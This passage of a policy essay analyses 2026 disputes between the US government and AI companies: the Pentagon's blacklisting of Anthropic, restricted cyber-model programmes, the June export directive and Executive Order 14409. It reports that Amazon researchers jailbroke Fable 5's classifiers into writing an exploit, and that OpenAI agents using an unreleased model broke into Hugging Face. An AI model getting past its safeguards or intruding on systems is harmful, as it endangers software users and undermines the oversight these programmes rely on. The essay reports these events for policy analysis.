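These are the company's own estimates, made to persuade a judge that it had suffered harm. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen and its federal contracts had not ended. Lin answered that this was because her injunction had restored the earlier situation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic said the designation had already cost it billions. The surviving designation covers only Pentagon work, so it should cost Anthropic much less than the measures Hegseth announced in February.

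### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case rests on accountability. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but neither chooses a supplier's executives. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". A commander who plans around a tool also needs to know that its maker will not add a new exception in the next version. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control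 over lawful military uses.

Anthropic did not claim a right to set military policy. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he offered to leave. Companies often turn down work they think is unsafe or wrong, and a manufacturer often knows better than its customer what its product cannot do. That knowledge is most relevant to the limit on autonomous weapons, which was based on doubts about Claude's reliability, although the Pentagon also tests the models it uses and could reach its own view.

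The limit on surveillance is harder to judge. If the law has not caught up with AI, Congress is the proper body to change it, and a supplier's contract is a poor substitute for legislation. Until Congress acts, however, a contract that allows "all lawful uses" lets the officials who want to use the tool decide how far surveillance should go within existing law.

Both principles can hold if the Pentagon buys from someone else, which Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said it should have done. But unlike ordinary buyers, the Pentagon also received Claude inside contractors' software. Refusing to sign with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from that software, so some instruction to contractors was reasonable. The department could have written a term into its own contracts instead of using a label meant for saboteurs.

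Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic is much harder to defend. Lin's March opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, includes the example of a defence contractor that uses Claude to run its customer service chatbot. Forcing that company to switch chatbots would take a customer from Anthropic without making any weapon more reliable.

### Why neither side gave way

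The bargaining formula helps explain how a disagreement over two uses could end the whole relationship. In the earlier example, the two sides had a total gain of 20 to share when the company's alternative was worth 10. Suppose that accepting Anthropic's limits would mean a loss of d for the government, including from the precedent it would set for other suppliers, and that dropping them would mean a loss of k for Anthropic, including damage to its reputation and its staff's trust. The total gain would then be 20 − d with the limits and 20 − k without them. If d and k are both more than 20, no price makes either deal worthwhile for both sides.

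The gain from a deal was small because both sides had good alternatives. OpenAI, Google and xAI were ready to sell to the Pentagon, which kept using Claude while it switched. Anthropic had its commercial customers. If the Pentagon had had no other supplier, or if Anthropic had depended on defence as a submarine builder does, the gain would have been much larger and one of them would probably have given way.

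Hegseth's threat was meant to make Anthropic's alternative to a deal worse. If refusal left the company at −30 instead of 10, the gain from a deal would rise from 20 to 60, and Anthropic should have given in unless k was above 60. It refused anyway, perhaps because it valued the limits that highly, expected the courts to weaken the punishment (as Lin's injunction did within a month), or hoped that refusing would win it customers elsewhere.

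The Pentagon was also showing its other suppliers the consequences of refusing its terms. Anthropic argues in its petition that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), stressing the uncertainty for other contractors. If the ruling stands, the next company to refuse a Pentagon term will have to expect to be excluded from defence work as well as to lose a contract.

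Congress could remove that threat. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War summary judgment* (2026), the July version of next year's defence bill would forbid the Pentagon from designating an American company for declining contract terms. Such a rule might also benefit the Pentagon, because a company that fears the label may charge more to work with the military or keep its best model out of defence systems.

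## Access programmes run by the companies in spring 2026

Less than six weeks after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that several of those agencies wanted. Anthropic considered it too good at breaking into computers to sell to the public, so it gave access to about 50 organisations it had chosen. OpenAI expanded a similar programme a week later. OpenAI had set the precedent in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI withheld the model for fear of misuse and released a much smaller version. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages while sharing the model with partners, and published the full model later that year.

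### Project Glasswing

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch page of 7 April, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of these flaws, and developed many of the exploits (working methods of using them), without human guidance.

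One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

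Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to offer models of similar ability widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It named eleven outside partners and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a word or part of one.

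In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. One objection from officials was that more users would leave the government too little computing power. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)). On 2 June, after what it described as close collaboration with the government, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications among the new sectors, and estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which began a more formal government role in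 choosing partners.

Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* reports that Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access to the model in spring 2026.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from the code's owner or from someone planning to attack it. Automated filters that block such requests also block honest security work. OpenAI therefore loosened the filters for people who had verified their identity.

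In April OpenAI opened its Trusted Access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals could verify their identity online, while companies applied through an OpenAI representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised "clear, objective criteria" and rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI still decided who got its most permissive model, which it limited at first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

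By May the programme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares their responses to a request for an exploit of a flaw that was already public:

| Level in May 2026 | Intended work | Response to the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards | General use | Refuses, and may offer defensive help such as a scanner |
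| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking patches | Writes the exploit for a test system, but will not run it on a live one |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Builds a tool to run the exploit on a live target |

OpenAI said that this first GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than the ordinary model, and not much more capable. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the full version, released weeks later on 22 June, turned 39.5% of a set of known flaws into working exploits, compared with about 26% for GPT-5.5.

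Daybreak, announced in May, combines these models with OpenAI's code-scanning tool and a network of security companies. In August OpenAI renamed the two restricted levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In OpenAI's own test, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol model complied with 1.5% of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login, the same model under Blue with 2.0%, and the specialised model under Red with 95% (OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026)). Blue mainly stops filters from interrupting routine defensive work, and only Red helps much with attacks. Applicants go through identity checks, sign legal statements and accept monitoring, and since September individual users have needed hardware security keys.

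### Governments as applicants

OpenAI demonstrated its model to about 50 federal cyber-defence staff in Washington in April. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers, a source told Axios (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*). OpenAI also began briefing close allies so that they could apply.

Government access to Mythos Preview was less orderly. In April, the National Security Agency was using it despite the Pentagon's designation, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was evaluating it. Axios reported that month that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, did not have access. Anthropic had briefed the agency on the model's abilities. CISA got full access only in early June, two months after the first companies, and the White House had still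 not set clear rules for using the model (Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026)).

Anthropic may not have caused the delay. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and the national cyber director and the Treasury were negotiating access for civilian agencies while the administration was still fighting Anthropic in court. Axios reported that by late April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around its own designation. Whatever the cause, some of the companies that look to CISA for threat warnings could study the new danger before CISA could.

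A government agency that wants to use a cyber model must apply to the company and meet the company's tests. By contrast, when SpaceX wanted to launch military satellites, the Air Force set the tests, and SpaceX spent two years passing them. Treating a ministry like any other customer limits political favouritism and gives small agencies the same route as large ones. But it also means that an agency with a legal duty to protect the power grid gets no priority over a bank that protects itself. The company can also refuse access, and it may see sensitive material, since an agency's requests could reveal where its own systems are weak. OpenAI warned in April that customers who did not let it keep records of their requests might face limits on its most permissive models.

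Anthropic has since published its terms in *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated in October. It asks a government team that tests defences by attacking them for its leader's name, its approximate size, confirmation that someone in authority approves each test, and proof of skill. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The US government now also helps Anthropic review every application for the highest tier.

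The government had more bargaining power than its place in the queue for access suggests, because OpenAI offered an alternative within a week of Glasswing's launch. An agency unhappy with Anthropic's terms could apply to OpenAI instead. The alternative was only partial at first, because GPT-5.4-Cyber was a more permissive version of a model already on sale, whereas Mythos Preview was a new and stronger model.

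### Who got in first

Early access could entrench the AI companies that control it, or the customers they admit. The organisations that the two companies named in April were mostly large and well known. OpenAI published its list in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

| Type | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud, software and internet services | Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft | Cloudflare, Oracle |
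| Chips and network equipment | Broadcom, Cisco, Nvidia | Cisco, Nvidia |
| Banks and investment firms | JPMorgan Chase | Bank of America, BlackRock, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, US Bank |
| Security companies | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | CrowdStrike, iVerify, Palo Alto Networks, SpecterOps, Zscaler |
| Open-source bodies | Linux Foundation | None on the list |

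The table understates open-source involvement. OpenAI had given more than 1,000 open-source projects free security scanning, and Anthropic let the people who maintain such projects apply for access to Mythos Preview.

The programmes show little sign of having locked customers in to one AI company. Five of Glasswing's eleven outside partners also appear on OpenAI's list. The free credits resemble the early discounts that Farrell and Klemperer describe, but a company already using both models can leave either fairly easily. Anthropic did not keep its lead for long. It expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and eleven weeks after Glasswing began, OpenAI reported a record score on CyberGym, a standard test of reproducing known flaws.

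According to a May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), most partners admitted to the programme had each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's previous best model.

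Those outside the programmes paid the normal price for publicly available models, whose filters could interrupt legitimate security work. Security professionals could apply to have some filters removed. Anthropic said its customers had used one of these public models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

The disadvantage was probably worst for small security firms, because their larger competitors could build the restricted models into products. OpenAI's partner programme lets security companies use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access on behalf of their clients, but keeps "direct model access in the hands of participating partners". Forrester's *Project Glasswing Shows That AI Will Break The Vulnerability Management Playbook* had warned that approved partners would control a system for finding and cataloguing flaws.

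By October, newcomers had a clear way to apply for access. Anthropic's current programme has three tiers, all of which include its strongest models. It aims to answer applications for the lowest tier in two days and for the middle tier in two weeks, though demand has slowed responses for the middle tier. A small testing firm without other credentials must have been in business for a year and employ two certified testers. These conditions are modest, but they came six months after Glasswing's launch. Anthropic also said that existing Glasswing members would move to the highest tier. Any other applicant for that tier must show what it cannot do in the tier below and go through a review with no target date.

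### Whether the head start worked

Both companies defend restricted access by arguing that attackers will soon have similar models, so defenders need time to repair their software first. An Anthropic official called this "a shot in the arm to defense" (Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026)), and the company hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders". The argument depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find before attackers can find them too.

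Anthropic publishes a count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 to maintainers, who had patched 97 (6%), according to figures copied to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November it had reported 5,087, of which 629 (12%) had been patched (Anthropic, 2026). Its list then contained 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94%, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 reports without outside review.

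Some of the delay therefore came from Anthropic's own process and some from maintainers, many of them volunteers. Several maintainers asked the company to slow down. The count probably misses some repairs, because maintainers do not always announce them, but a patch protects only the users who install it.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, complained that almost none of the flaws had patches, and objected to Anthropic's "trust us" attitude to data. Anthropic accepts that public models can find many vulnerabilities. It has stronger evidence on attacks, as Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos is also better at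 finding flaws, but only compared with an earlier Anthropic model.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an independent check after nearly five months, found other problems. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches, but its detailed ledger listed 202. In 18 cases, someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but he took the figures from Anthropic's own records.

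OpenAI's open-source project, Patch the Planet, pays security researchers to check findings and prepare patches before maintainers see them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 issues identified and 458 patches accepted, or about 24%. The two companies count different things, so the gap between 12% and 24% is weak evidence that one model is better. It more plausibly suggests that paying people to write patches helps, which a company could also do with a model that everyone can use.

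The head start therefore seems to have worked best for organisations with engineers who could repair their own code, such as Mozilla and Cloudflare. Open-source projects got long lists of problems but much less help fixing them, at least until the companies put more money into patching. These figures measure flaws and repairs, so they don't show how many attacks the programmes prevented. In May, Anthropic described one prevented crime, a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer at a partner bank that began with a compromised email account and fake phone calls.

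## The June 2026 export directive and the approved-customer releases

In June 2026 the US government forced an AI model off the market three days after its launch. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly decided for themselves who could use their strongest models. Export control law is meant to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department used it to stop Anthropic from offering the model to foreigners, and the company responded by cutting off access for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI let the Trump administration approve the first customers for its new model.

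### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing. Only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Fable 5, the public version of the same model, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that might help a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

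Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that led the model to identify some software flaws and in one case to write code exploiting a flaw. Amazon supplies much of Anthropic's computing power, has invested about $8 billion in the company and has committed up to $25 billion more, according to Fortune (2026). When the administration learned of the researchers' report, it asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

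The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology and science advisers, said that Anthropic refused and put its consumer product ahead of safety. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official making a similar charge. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find.

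Anthropic has the better evidence about this jailbreak. It later tested eight other models, including weaker ones of its own and a Chinese one, and all eight could produce the same exploit. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond what other public models already posed. But officials had some reason to worry about future jailbreaks, because Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

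At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented one of Anthropic's customers.

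Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in. A payment card or internet address may suggest a customer's location but not their citizenship, and the directive applied to a French engineer in Ohio as much as to one in Paris. Many people also use Claude through other companies' software, so Anthropic may never learn who they are. It therefore switched off both models for all users, while its older models stayed available.

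### Eighteen days of negotiation

The following week, Trump and Amodei both attended the G7 summit in Evian, France. After a meeting with company leaders, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security. European leaders hoped to join the conversation but did not get to discuss the directive, according to RUSI. The main news from the summit was that the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to grade the severity of flaws in AI models.

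On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. It also let Anthropic's foreign staff work on that model again, but Fable 5 stayed offline. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

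Mythos 5, the less restricted model, thus returned before the safer Fable 5. This makes sense if the government was mainly concerned with who was using the models, because officials can vet 100 organisations by name but not the public. It fits less well with the stated worry that a weakness in Fable 5 gave access to abilities Mythos 5 offers openly.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts ordinary coding work more often. It also promised the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with computing power for testing, teams for joint research and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for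 nearly two years. Mythos 5 was still available only to a limited set of American organisations in early July.

### OpenAI's approved customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, on 26 June, hours before Anthropic announced the partial return of Mythos 5. OpenAI had shown the model to the government in advance and, at the administration's request, first released it to about 20 approved customers, whom it did not name publicly. According to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, OpenAI shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback.

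OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a general release. OpenAI judged that Sol had not reached the level of cyber ability the company considers critical. Sol found flaws in two web browsers but did not produce a complete working attack without human help.

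The Commerce Department's testing centre evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI made Sol generally available on 9 July, after the administration approved the release. Quartz (2026) reports that Lutnick, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director all took part, and that OpenAI was also discussing a possible government stake in the company.

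| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First release | 9 June, to the public | 9 June, to a few partners | 26 June, to about 20 customers |
| Government action | Export directive, 12 June | Export directive, 12 June | Request before launch |
| Access during the restriction | Nobody | Nobody until 26 June, then over 100 US organisations | Approved customers only |
| General release | Restored 1 July | None planned | 9 July |

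Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, described the process as "No law. No process. No oversight", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called it an informal licensing regime. Days before the directive, the administration had issued an executive order that avoided mandatory licensing. Axios reported that Sacks wanted to avoid it because he feared it would favour the largest AI companies. An informal regime could also favour them, since OpenAI's chief executive could call Lutnick directly and the company could send engineers to Washington at short notice, which a smaller developer might struggle to do.

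### Whether using a model is an export

American export controls apply to technical information as well as goods. If a California company shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in its own office, the law can treat this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a licence, which takes effect at once. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

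According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department claimed two powers for its letter to Anthropic. The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second comes from a regulation that allows a licence requirement when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers quickly noticed a mismatch between this regulation and the letter, which covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries.

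The larger dispute is over whether a company exports a model by letting people use it. Sending a model's weights abroad is fairly easy to call an export, since anyone who has them can run a copy. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule controlling the export of weights, which the Trump administration abandoned that May. But Fable 5's weights never leave the computers that serve it. Users type requests and get answers, much as with any online software. The department had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

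The department's best argument may be distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this. If foreigners can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access starts to resemble transferring the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough and compares the situation to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously work back from object code to the source code, yet the export rules don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

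*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework plausible on its face. It suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to build cyberweapons. This would justify controls on those answers, but it would support a ban on all use by foreigners only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was in dispute.

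No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes AI tools for lawyers and has staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive but dropped the case once access returned. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already written to Lutnick to ask for his evidence and legal reasoning (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the directive and had not needed to.

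The directive may have singled out foreigners because export control was the only tool officials could use within days. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that this is the most likely reason and that the directive was not an attempt to cut off Europe. The shutdown of Fable 5 within the United States supports this reading, since the government had no obvious interest in denying the model to Americans who were not a security concern.

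### What the shutdown cost each side

Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its newest public model. The immediate loss was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could go back to an older Claude model. But they could also switch to OpenAI, and some might not have returned after a long ban. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, a month after investors had valued it at $965 billion. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, reasoning that the company would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its main product at short notice. In October, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that the prospectus warned that government actions could reduce the company's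 revenue and damage its reputation.

Customers had no part in the dispute or its resolution. Legion said that every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, according to TechSpot. That is a litigant's claim about a model it had used for three days, but a small company that had just rebuilt its product around Fable 5 could have been in real difficulty. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that customers abroad, including government users in allied countries, lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Organisations using Mythos 5 to repair their software lost it for two weeks. Older models could do some of the same work, so it is unclear how much the interruption slowed the repairs.

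The directive's harm to the government was mostly political. It angered allies, gave them a reason to consider Chinese models, and made American companies look like unreliable suppliers. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, so officials also wanted a quick settlement. The directive made it harder to fix the models as the government wanted, because it barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on them.

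### Why Anthropic settled

In the earlier bargaining example, a punishment lowered a_F, the company's alternative to a deal, from 10 to −30, which cut the price from 40 to 20 under the equal-split rule. In June, the bargaining was over the terms on which Anthropic could sell its own model, so the equivalent of a lower price was stricter filters and more access for government testers. A negative a_F fits the June directive better than it fits an ordinary lost sale, because Anthropic stood to lose business unrelated to the government.

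The equal-split rule is a reasonable guide here because the penalty was already in force when the main talks began. But the calculation must also include the government's losses. If the ban costs the company 40 and the government 20, a_G falls from 50 to 30, and the price is ½(100 − 30 + 20 − 30) = 30. If the ban costs each side 40, the price returns to 40 and the government gains nothing from the ban. Because the government's costs were also rising, it could not expect to get everything it wanted by waiting.

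The settlement is consistent with this. Anthropic gave the government more access and a stricter filter but kept Fable 5 on general sale, although officials had first wanted it withdrawn. The government dropped the licence requirement but published no standard limiting its future use of that power.

Anthropic's large commercial business helped it refuse the Pentagon in February, because it could do without the contract. The export directive hit that business directly, and Anthropic could not replace its public customers if the government barred it from serving them. Hegseth had also tried to drive away Anthropic's customers, but he acted through defence contractors, and a judge suspended his order within a month. The export directive took effect the evening it was issued and ended before any court considered it. Anthropic probably had the money to hold out for longer, since it had $131 billion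 on hand when it filed its prospectus (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), but the money would not have stopped its customers from moving to competitors in the meantime.

But the government also asked for less in June. The Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to give up its two limits, on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the company treated as matters of principle. The June settlement consisted largely of testing and cooperation that Anthropic already favoured, and Amodei had written that month that governments should be able to block dangerous models under a fair process. In the earlier formula, k, the loss to Anthropic from conceding, was therefore much smaller. So the settlement doesn't show that Anthropic would have dropped the two limits if the government had threatened its public sales in February.

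The government's most lasting gain may be its leverage over the other AI companies. OpenAI agreed to a staggered release two weeks after the directive. It had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the administration and may have agreed anyway, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary process. A company would have to consider this when deciding whether to volunteer its next model for testing.

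## Executive Order 14409 and the trusted-partner framework

The voluntary process that Kessler mentioned comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the government forced Fable 5 off the market. The order invites AI companies to give the government access to their strongest models before anyone else outside the company, and to choose the next users together with officials. In Glasswing and Daybreak, by contrast, the companies ran the privileged tier and government agencies had to apply for access.

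### Testing agreements before the order

Until then the government's role had mostly been to test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examines models for risks such as cyberattacks and other misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to limited tests under the Biden administration. In early May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let CAISI see their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). CAISI's findings could influence how and when a company released a model, but officials were not blocking releases.

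Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the White House was considering an order under which executives and officials would design a process for vetting all new models. One option was a formal government review, but some officials wanted the government to have first access without the power to block releases. The final order took the second approach, at least on paper.

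The White House withdrew an earlier version of the order a few weeks before the signing, when technology executives had already gathered for the ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that officials had considered a 90-day review period, which they cut to 30 days.

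### How the order works

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the process. Officials first develop classified tests of a model's advanced cyber abilities and set the threshold above which it counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, decides whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can ask for a decision while still building the model.

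The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure.

The order's 30-day period comes before the partners get a model, although news reports often describe it as the wait before public sale. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

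Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. A standard clause later in the order states that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A company that fails to become a trusted partner therefore cannot sue under the order, though it might find grounds in another law, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon.

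Another section directs CISA to help agencies, states and small operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI named in April were mostly large, so a government-run tier could in principle reach more small operators than the companies' programmes did.

The law firm Ropes & Gray stresses that it is unusual to put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial products. Federal standards are normally published in draft for public comment, but here a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered. A foreign developer would also have to hand its model to an American intelligence agency, which its own government might not welcome.

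### The August framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the details. On 4 August the White House showed the resulting framework to a group of companies and said it would not publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. The accounts may refer to different parts of the day.

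Public information comes from people at those meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that a covered model must be closed (its developer does not publish the weights), have state-of-the-art abilities, and pose national security risks. Nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) separately reported the exemption for open models.

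The order's definition covers only cyber ability and does not distinguish between open and closed models. The framework's definition seems to cover other national security risks, which might include help with biological weapons, but to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download. An open-weight model with the same cyber abilities is at least as dangerous as a closed one, because nobody can withdraw it. But the government can do little about an open model after its release, and many of the strongest come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review.

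Officials asked companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This makes the tests more accurate, but it also makes a review more burdensome for the company, because it has less work left to do on the model while it waits.

One rule is ambiguous about whose employees it covers. During the review, "employees would be limited from accessing models", which would be kept in high-security systems with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan takes this to mean the company's own staff. If so, the rule would address a real danger, since the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July were working with an unreleased model. It would also stop a company from using its best model in its own research for up to a month. If it means government employees, the rule is an ordinary way to protect trade secrets, and the access logs fit that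 reading better.

### Who approves the partners

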